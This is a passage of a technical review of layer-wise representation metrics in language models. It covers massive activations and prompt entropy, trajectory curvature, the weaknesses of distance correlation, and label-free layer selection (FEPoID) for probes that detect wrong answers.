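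The experiment is good evidence that the massive activation causes the low entropy. It is less clear how much spread remains afterwards, because the paper gives the values in bits but labels similar plots as normalised entropy. An entropy of 0.5 bits would mean a soft count of only 1.4 directions, so the layer would still be strongly compressed, whereas a normalised entropy of 0.5 would be half of the maximum, which is a wide spread.

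The ablation also changes how the model processes the text. Each attention head distributes a fixed total weight over the tokens it can see, and many heads put most of it on the BOS token, which adds almost nothing to their output. This pattern, called an attention sink, lets a head contribute very little when it has nothing useful to add. In Llama3 8B, 85 to 100% of heads in the affected layers showed this pattern before the ablation, and none did afterward. The heads therefore passed different information to the ordinary tokens, which probably changed those tokens' vectors too.

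A simpler check would be to run the model normally and leave the BOS token out when computing entropy. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues did not report this, and nobody seems to have published a full layer-by-layer curve of prompt entropy without the dominant tokens.

### What remains without the dominant tokens

The closest substitute is a measurement in Delisle and Tan's *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026). They took a middle layer's activations for about 10,000 tokens from Wikipedia paragraphs, subtracted the mean, and measured the share of variance along the strongest direction. They then repeated this without each text's first token, and again without any special tokens such as BOS.

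| Model | All tokens | Without first token | Also without special tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.7% | 3.9% | 3.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96.6% | 2.9% | 2.9% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 76.5% | 66.7% | 14.9% |
| Pythia 1.4B | 95.7% | 91.6% | 91.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 99.9% | 99.7% | 99.7% |

For Llama 3.1 8B, a top share of 96.6% means the entropy of these vectors is at most 0.43 nats, while a top share of 2.9% means it is at least 3.5 nats. This measure differs from prompt entropy because it combines tokens from many texts and subtracts the mean, but removing one token from each text eliminates almost all of the apparent compression.

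Dropping the first token isn't enough for every model, because other tokens can have massive activations too. For Qwen3 8B, Delisle and Tan removed the roughly 0.8% of tokens whose vectors were more than five times the median length. The top share fell from 99.7% to 2.9% at layer 7, from 99.1% to 2.5% at layer 18, and from 75.0% to 7.9% at layer 30. Of the three, layer 30 went from the least dominated by a single direction to the most. A few tokens can therefore change how layers rank, although three layers can't show the whole curve.

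The top direction's share of the variance also depends on the length of the text, because a single vector with a large norm contributes a smaller fraction of the total when there are more ordinary vectors. In a middle layer of Pythia 160M, the top direction held 88% of the variance with passages of 128 tokens, 67% with 512, and 33% with 2,049. An entropy curve measured on short snippets may therefore look quite different from one measured on full documents.

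### Do the good features depend on the valley?

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues argue that compression helps with embedding tasks such as classification, clustering and retrieval. These tasks need a few broad properties of a text, such as its topic, but little of the detail. If a layer keeps those properties in a few directions and drops the rest, a linear probe or a distance comparison should find them more easily. Predicting the next token needs the detail, which would explain why prediction keeps improving in the layers after the entropy valley. They also point out that embedding performance peaked within the compressed phase.

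The match in depth is weak evidence because the reported compressed phase covers roughly 20 to 85% of the network's depth, so a layer chosen at random would fall inside it about two times out of three.

A more serious problem is that their theorem is about the BOS token, while their argument about features depends on the ordinary tokens being compressed. A layer whose ordinary tokens point in 100 perpendicular directions can still have almost no measured entropy. They also argue that attention sinks stop attention from mixing the tokens too much, but less mixing should keep the ordinary tokens more distinct rather than compress them.

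Massive activations could still help indirectly, by creating attention sinks that protect the ordinary tokens. The features would then depend on the massive activations, and low entropy would be a side effect. Or the middle layers may be useful simply because they are not yet specialised for predicting the next token, in which case the fall in entropy at a similar depth would be a coincidence.

Several results favour explanations in which compression isn't the cause:

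- In the tests by Skean and colleagues, intermediate layers of BERT and Mamba also beat the last layer, although neither model has a strong valley.
- Rizwan and colleagues found that embedding performance was weak where entropy was lowest and recovered only after entropy began to rise. One of their models, which lets every token attend to the whole text, had a similar dip in performance although its entropy was roughly constant.
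- In DINOv2, an image model that isn't autoregressive, Delisle and Tan found that one direction held 96% of the variance of the image-patch vectors at a late-middle layer. Yet in the ImageNet tests by Skean and colleagues, DINOv2's accuracy kept rising towards the final layers.

These comparisons are between models that differ in many ways, so none isolates the effect of the valley. The direct test would be to remove the massive activation and then train a probe on every layer. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues did not measure probe accuracy after their ablation, and nobody else seems to have either.

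The test would be hard to interpret in some models. When Delisle and Tan removed the dominant direction from the output of an early feed-forward step in Llama 3.1 8B, the prediction loss rose from 2.6 to 10.9 nats per token (a perplexity of about 13 to 55,000). Removing a random direction had no effect. If probes did badly on a model this damaged, that would prove little about compression. GPT-2 may be a better choice, because the same kind of removal hardly changed its loss.

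Delisle and Tan ran a related test with sparse autoencoders, which are small networks that rewrite each vector as a combination of a few learned components. They trained one on ordinary middle-layer vectors and another on the same vectors with the dominant direction removed, then trained probes on the 20 most informative components from each. In every model, the two average accuracies over four text classification tasks, including sentiment and news topics, differed by less than one percentage point. Probes therefore don't seem to need the dominant direction. But the language model still had its massive activations when it produced the vectors, so the result doesn't show whether the other directions would be equally useful if those activations had never formed.

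Researchers can test whether a language model needs the entropy valley by training one that lacks it, which avoids the damage caused by ablation. Wu, Sieberling and colleagues (2026), in *Variable-Width Transformers*, made the middle layers of a language model narrower than the outer ones. In their standard model with 2 billion parameters, middle-layer entropy fell almost to zero. The model with narrow middle layers, which had the same number of parameters, avoided this collapse. It also had a slightly lower loss (2.726 against 2.751) and higher average accuracy on 11 benchmarks (57.2% against 56.1%). Part of its higher entropy may come from how they measured it, because they included the coordinates that bypass the narrow layers. Sun and colleagues suppressed massive activations by changing how the network normalises its vectors, and this didn't make the model worse at language modelling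 either.

A good language model therefore doesn't need a deep valley. We don't yet know whether good middle-layer features need one, because Wu and colleagues did not probe individual layers. Probing every layer of their two models on the same tasks would help settle this. If accuracy peaks equally high in the middle of both, the valley isn't what makes those layers useful.

### Using prompt entropy to choose a layer

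On current evidence, having the lowest prompt entropy is a poor reason to choose a layer. Low entropy mostly shows where the model has massive activations, and in Llama3 8B almost every layer has them. Entropy differs very little between those layers, and the differences may have nothing to do with the text. The massive activations also start at nearly the same layer whatever the input, so choosing a layer by its entropy is much like using a fixed depth. In Pythia 410M, they started at layer 5 for every text that Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues tried.

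Whether the dominant token affects the features depends on the pooling rule. Last-token features leave out the BOS vector, so prompt entropy largely measures something the probe never receives. Mean pooling includes the BOS vector. In the example with 100 ordinary tokens, the BOS token adds a vector of length 0.99 to the mean, while the perpendicular ordinary tokens together add one of length 0.10, so two texts with unrelated content would have a cosine similarity of 0.99.

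If all texts have the same length, this addition is constant, and a probe with an intercept can ignore it. Otherwise, it varies with text length. For a text with only ten ordinary tokens, the BOS token adds a vector of norm 9.1, so distances between texts would mostly reflect how long they are. This could hurt clustering and retrieval in the layers where the massive activation is present.

It's therefore sensible to leave the dominant tokens out of both the entropy calculation and the mean. Removing tokens by vector length, as Delisle and Tan did for Qwen3 8B, is safer than removing only the first one. The cutoff needs checking at each layer, because a cutoff of 20 times the median length removed about 0.8% of tokens at layers 7 and 18 of that model but none at layer 30. Another option is to scale every token vector to length 1 before computing the entropy, so that no single token can dominate.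 Publishing the curves with and without this correction would show how much entropy falls in the middle layers for ordinary tokens.

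## Do layers with straighter token paths give better features?

Curvature measures how sharply the path of a text's token vectors turns, so unlike prompt entropy, it depends on the order of the tokens. Language models straighten these paths towards their middle layers, and more predictable text tends to have straighter paths. There is only weak evidence that layers with straighter paths give better features for other tasks.

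### Measuring the turns

Let $x_1, \dots, x_n$ be the token vectors of one text at one layer, and let $v_k = x_{k+1} - x_k$ be the step from one token to the next. The curvature is the average angle between consecutive steps:

$$c_k = \arccos\frac{v_k \cdot v_{k+1}}{\|v_k\|\,\|v_{k+1}\|}, \qquad \bar c = \frac{1}{n-2}\sum_{k=1}^{n-2} c_k$$

| Path | Average angle |
|---|---|
| Straight line | 0° |
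| Random walk in many dimensions, each step independent of the last | about 90° |
| Unrelated points, each token vector independent of the others | about 120° |
| Back and forth between two points | 180° |

A random walk gives 90° because two random directions in a high-dimensional space are almost perpendicular.

The value of 120° is less obvious. Suppose the token vectors are independent draws from one distribution. Its mean cancels out in the steps, so take it to be zero, and let $\sigma^2$ be the average squared length of a vector. The dot product of two consecutive steps is

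$$(x_2 - x_1)\cdot(x_3 - x_2) = x_2\cdot x_3 - x_2\cdot x_2 - x_1\cdot x_3 + x_1\cdot x_2$$

The three products of different vectors average zero, which leaves $-\sigma^2$. Each step has an average squared length of $2\sigma^2$. In many dimensions the values are close to these averages, so the cosine is about $-\sigma^2/(2\sigma^2) = -1/2$, and the angle is about 120°. In other words, a step to a random point usually leads away from the centre, and the next step tends to lead back.

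The angle also depends on how finely the path is divided. *MotionJEPA* (2026), which studies video, instead divides the path's length by the distance between its ends, partly because angles are more sensitive to the step size. In text, the tokenizer sets the step size, so curvature is hard to compare between models that split words differently. Some papers use "curvature" for something else. *The Curved Spacetime of Transformer Architectures* (2025) measures how the path of a single token turns from layer to layer.

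### From video frames to sentences

The idea comes from vision research. If each frame is treated as a list of pixel values, a video of someone walking traces a sharply bent path, which makes the next frame hard to extrapolate. In 2019, a team of vision scientists proposed that the brain straightens such paths to make them easier to predict. They asked people to tell apart pairs of frames from short clips and used the error rates to estimate how far apart the frames were in perception. For natural clips, the perceived path was straighter than the pixel path by a median of 23°. Artificial clips that faded evenly from one frame to another had straight pixel paths but curved perceived paths. Several networks trained to classify photographs did not straighten the paths of the natural clips.

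Hosseini and Fedorenko (2023), in *Large language models implicitly learn to straighten neural sentence trajectories*, applied the same measure to language models, which do learn by prediction. They ran 8,408 sentences of 6 to 19 words through the 48-layer GPT-2 XL. Average curvature started at about 120°, the value for unrelated points, and fell to about 110° in the middle layers. It then rose for some sentences. An untrained copy of the model showed no systematic change.

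The effect grew with model size across five GPT-2 models with 82 million to 1.6 billion parameters. Hosseini and Fedorenko also trained four copies of the smaller 12-layer GPT-2 on different amounts of text. The copy trained on 1 million tokens hardly straightened its paths. Straightening increased at 10 million tokens and again at 100 million, but measured relative to the first layer, it was no greater at 1 billion. Pythia, OPT and the recurrent model RWKV showed the same general pattern as GPT-2 XL. BERT, which doesn't learn by predicting the next token, also had lower curvature in its later layers.

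Two further results link curvature to prediction. When GPT-2 XL continued a sentence from its first three tokens, the model's continuation had a straighter path than the human one. Sentences with more predictable words also had straighter paths, with the strongest correlation around layer 20. That measure of predictability came from counts of three-word sequences in a large corpus, so it doesn't measure how well GPT-2 XL predicted the text.

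Part of the 10° fall could come from massive activations. In GPT-2's middle layers, the first token has an enormous vector, so the step from the first token to the second points in almost exactly the opposite direction to that vector. Ordinary steps are probably close to perpendicular to this direction, which would make the first angle about 90° instead of 120°. That would lower the average angle by $30/(n-2)$ degrees, or 7.5° for a six-token sentence and 1.8° for one of 19 tokens. Comparison with the untrained model can't rule this out, because massive activations appear only with training. Leaving out tokens with massive activations is therefore safer here too.

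### Is 110° straight enough to extrapolate?

Hosseini and Fedorenko suggest that straighter paths let the model predict the next state by linear extrapolation, which means continuing in the same direction. But at 110° the path still turns back more than it goes forward. If all steps have length $s$ and turn by an angle $\theta$, repeating the last step misses the next point by

$$s\sqrt{2 - 2\cos\theta}$$

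This error is $1.73s$ at 120° and $1.64s$ at 110°, while predicting no movement gives an error of only $s$. Simple extrapolation is more accurate only when the angle is below 60°.

A slowly changing context could explain the fall equally well. Suppose each token vector is the sum of a part specific to that token, with average squared length $\sigma^2$, and a context part that takes an independent random step at each token, with average squared length $w$. Then

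$$\cos\theta = -\frac{\sigma^2}{w + 2\sigma^2}$$

The angle is 120° when the context doesn't drift and falls towards 90° as the drift increases, reaching 110° when $w$ is about $0.92\sigma^2$. The context drifts in no consistent direction in this example, so its past steps don't help predict the next one. Hosseini and Fedorenko also mention slowly changing context as a possible explanation, and their experiments don't rule it out.

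Barenholtz (2026), in *Trajectory Dynamics in Language Model Hidden States Predict Human Processing Costs*, tested whether language models predict the next word by extrapolating in a straight line. At layer 6 of the 12-layer GPT-2, he fitted a line to the vectors of three consecutive words, extended it by one step, and measured the distance from that point to the next word's vector. If the model predicted words this way, surprising words should be further from the point. In about 10,000 words of stories, the correlation between this distance and the model's surprise was only 0.044. Two Pythia models gave nearly the same result.

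Barenholtz also found that the fitted direction and the next step had an average absolute cosine of 0.44, compared with 0.029 for random directions, and took this as a sign of short-range continuity. This is not evidence that the path keeps its direction, because the absolute value hides whether the path continues or turns back. Completely unrelated word vectors would give about 0.5, by the same calculation that gives 120°. The similarity fell to 0.10 one step later, but it would also do so for nearly unrelated vectors.

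### Does straightening the path change the predictions?

In *Representational Curvature Modulates Behavioral Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, King, Fedorenko and Hosseini (2026) compared curvature with next-token entropy, which is high when a model spreads its prediction over many possible tokens. For each token, they averaged the last three angles of the path leading up to it. In GPT-2 XL, average curvature was lowest near layer 23 of 48, and curvature predicted entropy best around the same layer. The correlation there was about 0.15, so curvature explained only about 2% of the variation in entropy. Pythia 2.8B showed the same pattern, which emerged during training.

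They then kept the text the same and changed the path by nudging one token's vector in a middle layer. Each nudge was a fifth of the length of the token's next step, and they tried 300 per token. When the nudges followed the directions of the text's own path, higher curvature came with higher entropy. Nudges in random directions, or in the directions in which vectors vary most overall, showed no reliable link. This is better evidence than a correlation across texts, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the angle. A nudge that straightens the path also adds some of the previous step to the vector, and the model may be responding to that change in content.

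Their training experiment tested the effect of curvature on a whole model. They trained 12-layer GPT-2 models on 100 million tokens with an auxiliary loss, an extra term in the quantity that training minimises:

$$L = L_{\text{prediction}} \pm \lambda\,\bar c$$

The extra term used the curvature at layers 7 and 8, and its weight $\lambda$ rose gradually from 0 to 0.01. The term rewards straight paths when its sign is positive, which produced the models they call "untangled". A negative sign produced the "tangled" models. They trained three models of each kind and three without the extra term.

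The untangled models had straighter paths in the middle layers and slightly lower entropy on all three test datasets. The tangled models had more curved paths and higher entropy on two of the three. Rewarding or penalising curvature in training can therefore shift a model's confidence a little. The comparison included only sentences whose curvature changed as intended in both kinds of model, so the average effect over all sentences may be smaller.

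However, the prediction loss on held-out text was about the same for all three kinds of model. The straighter models' predictions were more confident but no more accurate. This is evidence against the idea that larger models predict better because their paths are straighter, although the models tested were small and a stronger penalty might have had more effect. Applying the penalty at other layers consistently made the prediction loss worse.

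The link with prediction also depends on the kind of text. In *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models*, Hosseini, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Gemma 2 27B long lists of words generated by a random walk on a hidden grid, where each word could be followed only by one of its neighbours. With more of the list in context, the model gave valid next words higher scores and the paths in its middle layers became straighter. These scores and the straightening had a correlation of 0.99 across five context lengths. The straightening again doesn't require extrapolation, because if the model learns to arrange the word vectors like the grid, a random walk over them should turn by about 90° on average, compared with 120° for unrelated points.

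For question-and-answer prompts, the link disappeared. When the prompt listed countries and their capitals, more examples straightened the path through the repeated formatting between question and answer. The path through the answers stayed just as curved, even though the analysis included only correct answers. On a set of riddles, the path through the answer became more curved with more examples.

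### Why a straight layer may not suit another task

Skean and colleagues found a strong association between curvature and task scores in Pythia 410M, and Wang and colleagues tried selecting the layer with the lowest curvature. But curvature is lowest in the middle of many language models, so the association may again only reflect depth.

Vision models can have good features without straight paths. The image classifiers in the 2019 study recognised objects well without straightening videos. *Pixel-level Scene Understanding in One Token* (2026) found that DINOv2, whose features work well for many image tasks, follows highly jagged paths on video.

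Straightening can help when the training data or the task connects the shape of the path to what the features are used for. *Learning predictable and robust neural representations by straightening image sequences* (2024) trained a network to straighten videos of moving digits, and its vectors separated the digits without labels. The digit stayed the same within each video, so every path stayed within one class. *Control-Geometry Straightening for Sampling-Based Latent Planning* (2026) describes a curvature penalty that improved planning, a task that runs forward in time, in models that predict the results of actions. Sorting reviews by sentiment has no such connection to the angles between neighbouring tokens.

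The tangled and untangled models would allow a direct test. If straightness makes features better, probes on layers 7 and 8 should be more accurate in the untangled models than in the tangled ones. King and colleagues leave the effect on other tasks open.

Another reason to doubt curvature as a guide to features for classification is that it's computed within each text and ignores how texts are arranged relative to one another. For example, subtracting each text's mean vector from all of its token vectors leaves every step between tokens unchanged, so the curvature stays the same. But every text's mean-pooled vector becomes zero, so a probe on those vectors can't tell the texts apart. Subtracting the last token's vector instead does the same to last-token features.

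Curvature can also change without affecting a probe's accuracy. For example, shuffling the order of a text's token vectors after the model has computed them can change the curvature a lot, but it doesn't change their mean, so the accuracy of a probe on mean-pooled vectors stays exactly the same.

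## Can a label-free metric pick the right layer in a language model?

Researchers have used intrinsic dimension to pick good layers for at least one language-model task, detecting wrong answers, when they ignored a second peak in dimension near the end of the network. We don't yet know whether this works better than always using a middle layer. The evidence for entropy, curvature and invariance scores is weaker because it consists mainly of correlations, and a metric can correlate strongly with accuracy just because both change smoothly with depth.

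### Six metrics with nearly the same correlation

Skean and colleagues compared six metrics with average MTEB scores across the 24 layers of Pythia 410M. They used distance correlation, which runs from 0 to 1, to measure the association.

| Metric | Distance correlation with task scores |
|---|---|
| DiME | 0.86 |
| Curvature | 0.85 |
| InfoNCE | 0.84 |
| Prompt entropy | 0.81 |
| Dataset entropy | 0.81 |
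| LiDAR | 0.76 |

They concluded that the metrics capture what makes intermediate layers useful. But it's odd that such different metrics do this equally well. Curvature depends on the order of the tokens, DiME depends on how the model handles garbled spelling, and prompt entropy in this model depends largely on a few massive activations. All six values lie within 0.10 of each other, which would make sense if the metrics shared a common cause, such as depth.

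### What distance correlation leaves out

Let $x_i$ be the metric at layer $i$ and $y_i$ the task score there. Distance correlation starts from the gaps between every pair of layers, $a_{ij} = |x_i - x_j|$ and $b_{ij} = |y_i - y_j|$. From each entry of these two tables, subtract the mean of its row and the mean of its column, then add the mean of the whole table. With $A_{ij}$ and $B_{ij}$ for the results,

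$$\text{dCor} = \sqrt{\frac{\sum_{i,j} A_{ij}B_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,j} A_{ij}^2\,\sum_{i,j} B_{ij}^2}}}$$

Distance correlation is high when layers that differ a lot in the metric also differ a lot in accuracy. It uses only the size of these differences, so reversing the metric doesn't change it. If four layers have accuracies of 50, 60, 70 and 80%, metric values of 1, 2, 3 and 4 give a distance correlation of 1, and so do values of 4, 3, 2 and 1. Picking the layer with the highest metric value gives 80% accuracy in the first case and 50% in the second.

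Unlike ordinary correlation, this measure also picks up relationships that rise and then fall. That is useful for detecting dependence, but it makes a high value even less informative about which layer to pick. Consider an invented network with five layers that does best in the middle:

| | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 | dCor with accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%) | 50 | 60 | 70 | 60 | 50 | |
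| Layer number | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 0.53 |
| Distance from the middle layer | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1.00 |

The layer number has an ordinary correlation of zero with accuracy but a distance correlation of 0.53, and the distance from the middle layer has a distance correlation of 1. Neither uses the network's vectors. Small samples also inflate the usual estimate of distance correlation, which averages about a third for 24 pairs of unrelated, normally distributed numbers.

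The rank correlations of Skean and colleagues show the direction of each relationship, which was negative for every metric except possibly InfoNCE. A caption in the paper describes the InfoNCE relationship as positive, but the plotted values are negative and a later experiment relies on a negative relationship, so it's unclear whether the better layers had a higher or lower InfoNCE.

### Why depth inflates the agreement

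Because neighbouring layers are so similar, 24 layers contain much less evidence than 24 independent observations.

The ordinary correlation between two unrelated quantities, measured on 24 independent observations, has a standard deviation of about 0.2. If the quantities are unrelated random walks, the standard deviation is about 0.5, and longer walks don't reduce it. A correlation that would be convincing for independent data can therefore easily arise by chance between two smooth curves. The risk is even greater with real layer curves, because task scores often rise and then fall with depth while several metrics do the opposite.

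A metric's profile across layers could also be nearly the same for any input text. *Measuring Layer-wise Intrinsic Dimensionality of FFNs in LLMs via PCA* (2026) used PCA to count the dimensions in each layer's feed-forward step. The profiles for five English corpora correlated with each other at 0.953 to 0.990, and the profile for Chinese text was almost the same. This count is linear, unlike a TwoNN estimate, so other metrics may vary more. But a metric that behaved this way would pick nearly the same layer of a given model for every task, and using a fixed depth would do the same without computing a metric.

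A better analysis would compare many models at the same relative depth. At 50% depth, for example, one could check whether models with a higher metric value than average also have higher accuracy than average. Cheng and colleagues found that the ID peak and the rise in accuracy both come late in OPT, which is evidence of this kind, but from a single model.

### A correlation between subjects, not layers

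*Does Representation Matter?* (Skean, Arefin and colleagues, 2024), an earlier workshop paper by some of the same researchers, compared entropy with accuracy in Llama3 8B on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. The correlation across subjects was −0.43, so Llama3 did somewhat better on subjects whose questions had lower entropy in its intermediate layers.

The correlation between entropy and accuracy can't show which layer to use, because accuracy is measured for the whole model, so a subject's accuracy is the same whichever layer supplies the entropy. The correlation also explains only about 18% of the variation between subjects. Law questions and algebra questions differ in length and wording as well as difficulty, and those differences could affect both entropy and accuracy.

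Skean and colleagues found no such relationship in Mamba2 8B and linked this to its weaker compression. A simpler explanation is that Mamba2 answered only 26.76% of the questions correctly, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Its differences in accuracy between subjects were probably mostly noise, which no metric could have predicted.

### Picking a layer by DiME or entropy

Skean and colleagues also tried using the metrics to choose layers. For each of the 32 MTEB tasks, they computed DiME, InfoNCE and dataset entropy on the task's own texts and took the layer with the lowest value. With DiME, this raised the average score of Pythia 410M by 3%.

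In the 2024 paper's tests on 32 MTEB tasks, the last layer of Pythia 410M averaged 49.8% and the best layer 53.3%, a difference of 3.5 points. DiME recovered about 86% of that difference if the 3% gain means percentage points, or about 43% if it means 3% of the last layer's score.

The method also wasn't entirely label-free. Skean and colleagues chose the layer with the lowest DiME because DiME correlated negatively with the scores, which they needed labelled tasks to find out. A low DiME is supposed to indicate poor invariance, so someone relying on the theory alone would have picked the layer with the highest value. A stricter test would use some models and tasks to decide whether to pick the highest or lowest value, then apply that rule to others.

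In the slides for their talk, Skean and colleagues report that taking the layer with the lowest prompt entropy improves performance by 5 to 10%. The upper end looks high next to the 2024 results, where even the best layer scored only 7.0% higher than the last in Pythia 410M, 8.5% in Mamba 130M and 3.2% in LLM2Vec 8B, a version of Llama3 adapted for embeddings. The gains may be larger in other models. The slides also suggest testing the layers between 20 and 70% depth, which is a layer sweep over half the network.

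### A direct test: detecting wrong answers

Wang and colleagues ran a more informative test. They compared several methods of choosing a layer by training a probe on each method's chosen layer and measuring the probe's accuracy. The task was hallucination detection, here meaning predicting from a language model's hidden vectors whether the answer it has just given is wrong.

The choice of layer can matter a great deal for this kind of task. In *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), a five-dimensional probe for correct answers scored 0.52 at layer 0, barely above chance, and 0.92 at layer 23. Increasing the probe from one dimension to five at layer 23 only raised the score from 0.86 to 0.92. However, much of the difference between layers comes from the very poor first layer, which nobody would choose. It is harder to find the best of the reasonable layers.

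The main experiment of Wang and colleagues had four steps:

1. A language model answered questions from five datasets in at most 30 tokens. Three of the datasets (CoQA, SQuAD and PsiLoQA) supplied a passage containing the relevant information, and two (HotpotQA and TriviaQA) supplied only the question.
2. An answer that matched the reference exactly counted as correct. Another language model judged the rest.
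3. At every layer, they took the vector of the last token of the answer and trained a small neural network on it as a probe. Each dataset provided 9,000 answers for training and 1,000 for validation.
4. They measured the probe's AUROC on 7,405 to 10,000 further answers. AUROC is the chance that the probe correctly orders a random pair made up of one right and one wrong answer, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

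They did this with five Llama and Mistral models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. They also tested two of the models on summaries from HaluEval and CNN/Daily Mail, where the probe had to predict whether a summary was faithful to the document.

Each criterion then chose a layer:

| Criterion | Layer chosen | Labels needed |
|---|---|---|
| RankMe | highest value | no |
| Curvature | lowest value | no |
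| Maximum ID, from TwoNN | highest value | no |
| First effective peak of ID (FEPoID) | first main peak of the ID profile | no |
| Validation loss | lowest loss of the trained probe | yes |
| Relative gradient norm | highest value | yes |
| Gradient signal-to-noise ratio | highest value | yes |

The last two criteria come from research on which layers to retrain. The relative gradient norm divides the size of the gradient of the probe's validation loss by the size of the probe's weights. The signal-to-noise ratio is meant to measure how consistent the gradients are. Wang and colleagues took a large gradient as a sign that the features help the probe learn, but it can also mean the probe still fits the validation data badly.

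### How the first-peak rule works

Choosing the layer with the highest intrinsic dimension often failed because its profile across layers had two peaks, one in the intermediate layers and a second, often higher, near the output. On HotpotQA, TriviaQA and PsiLoQA, the maximum often fell in very late layers, where the probes did worse. Wang and colleagues suggest that the first peak reflects abstract meaning, in line with the findings of Cheng and colleagues, and that the second appears because the model brings back surface detail to predict the next token. Their criterion, FEPoID, therefore selects the first peak, with a filter to exclude small early bumps.

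The procedure starts by computing the ID $d_\ell$ at each of the $L$ layers and listing the local maxima, the layers with a higher ID than both neighbours. It then checks each maximum, starting from the shallowest, against the next $w$ layers. With $e = \min(\ell + w, L)$ for the end of this window, it discards the maximum at layer $\ell$ if

$$d_\ell < d_e \quad\text{and}\quad d_{\ell+1} < d_{\ell+2} < \dots < d_e$$

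The ID must rise at every step from the layer after the peak to the end of the window, and it must end higher than it was at the peak. The rule selects the first maximum that survives, or the shallowest maximum if none does.

Suppose a network with 12 layers has this profile:

| Layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ID | 8 | 11 | 10 | 12 | 15 | 18 | 17 | 14 | 12 | 16 | 20 | 19 |

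The local maxima are at layers 2, 6 and 11. With $w = 3$, the window for layer 2 ends at layer 5. The ID rises from 10 to 12 to 15 in that window and ends above layer 2's 11, so the rule discards layer 2. The window for layer 6 ends at layer 9, where the ID is only 12, so the rule picks layer 6. The maximum-ID rule would have picked layer 11.

A longer window filters out fewer bumps here. With $w = 7$, the window for layer 2 runs to layer 9. The ID there is still higher than 11, but it has fallen since layer 6, so the second condition fails. The filter therefore keeps layer 2, and the rule selects it. In general, with $w = 7$, the filter keeps an early bump unless the ID then rises six times in a row (or up to the last layer, if that comes sooner). The paper describes a much stricter filter, which removes early peaks followed by higher values within the window.

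Wang and colleagues used $w = 7$ for four of the models and $w = 3$ for the smallest, Llama 3.2 1B. They report that the results hardly changed over a wide range of window sizes. This would make sense if most real profiles rise to the first main peak without an early bump, because the filter would then have nothing to remove. The choice of window could matter much more on a noisier profile, such as one computed from fewer inputs.

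### Results on question answering

The table gives the average AUROC over the five question-answering datasets.

| Criterion | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Mistral 7B Instruct | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEPoID | 0.7253 | 0.8531 | 0.7895 | 0.7542 | 0.7061 |
| Validation loss | 0.7250 | 0.8457 | 0.7853 | 0.7536 | 0.7105 |
| Curvature | 0.6970 | 0.8472 | 0.7695 | 0.7204 | 0.7022 |
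| Maximum ID | 0.6843 | 0.8071 | 0.7373 | 0.7238 | 0.6476 |
| RankMe | 0.6860 | 0.7394 | 0.7013 | 0.6696 | 0.6102 |
| Relative gradient norm | 0.6879 | 0.7713 | 0.7240 | 0.7008 | 0.6339 |
| Signal-to-noise ratio | 0.6028 | 0.7436 | 0.6320 | 0.6145 | 0.6361 |

A bad choice of layer hurt performance substantially. On Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the probes chosen by signal-to-noise ratio did worse than a simple word-overlap score, which reached 0.6196 without using hidden vectors. FEPoID had the best average in four of the five models, and validation loss did slightly better in the fifth.

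The averages don't show how consistent these differences were, so counting the winner in each of the 25 combinations of model and dataset gives a clearer comparison.

| FEPoID compared with | FEPoID better | Equal | FEPoID worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| RankMe | 25 | 0 | 0 |
| Curvature | 22 | 1 | 2 |
| Maximum ID | 17 | 8 | 0 |
| Validation loss | 11 | 7 | 7 |

The tied scores are identical to four decimal places, probably because both criteria picked the same layer. FEPoID was clearly the best of the label-free metrics here, and it sometimes scored much higher than maximum ID. On TriviaQA with the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, FEPoID's layer scored 0.8136 and the layer with the highest ID scored 0.6179.

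FEPoID and validation loss won similar numbers of comparisons, splitting the 18 that weren't ties 11 to 7. If each were a coin toss, a split at least that uneven would happen nearly half the time. But FEPoID lost by a wide margin on TriviaQA with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, where it scored 0.7516 and the layer with the lowest validation loss scored 0.7861. Its gap to the oracle there was therefore at least 3.45 points. Wang and colleagues plot the average gap for FEPoID and two other detection methods, but not for the other ways of choosing a layer for the same probe.

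Curvature did better than expected, given the doubts about it, coming within 0.6 points of FEPoID in Mistral and 0.4 in Llama 3.2 1B. But this may again be an effect of depth, since the straightest layer is often a middle one.

### The choice of token mattered more

Llama 3.1 8B Instruct often kept writing after answering the question, repeating itself or drifting off topic until it reached the token limit. The last token of such an answer is a poor place to look for signs of whether the answer was right, so Wang and colleagues repeated the experiment with the last token of the first sentence.

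With FEPoID choosing the layer, the average for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct rose from 0.7253 to 0.8752. This 15-point gain is far larger than FEPoID's 4-point gain over maximum ID in the original set-up. Mistral improved only from 0.8531 to 0.8687 because it usually stopped after one sentence. FEPoID now had the best average in all five models, but it led validation loss by only 0.04 to 0.60 points.

The estimated ID of the chosen layers hardly changed when a different pooling rule made the probes much better. ID may therefore help to choose between layers once the pooling rule is fixed, but it did not reflect the large difference between the two rules.

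### Summaries and computing time

FEPoID's lead was larger on summaries. It had the best score for both datasets in both models.

| Criterion | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Mistral 7B Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| FEPoID | 0.6080 | 0.7711 |
| Maximum ID | 0.5997 | 0.7342 |
| RankMe | 0.5924 | 0.7009 |
| Validation loss | 0.5910 | 0.7116 |
| Relative gradient norm | 0.5767 | 0.7297 |
| Curvature | 0.5708 | 0.7409 |
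| Signal-to-noise ratio | 0.5501 | 0.7098 |

The Llama scores are all so close to chance that their order means little. FEPoID's strongest result is in Mistral, where it beat validation loss by 6 points. Part of that gap may arise because validation loss penalises a probe for being overconfident as well as for ranking answers wrongly, while AUROC, the final test, depends only on the ranking. Choosing the layer with the highest validation AUROC would be a closer supervised comparison, and it would use the same trained probes and labels. Wang and colleagues did not include it.

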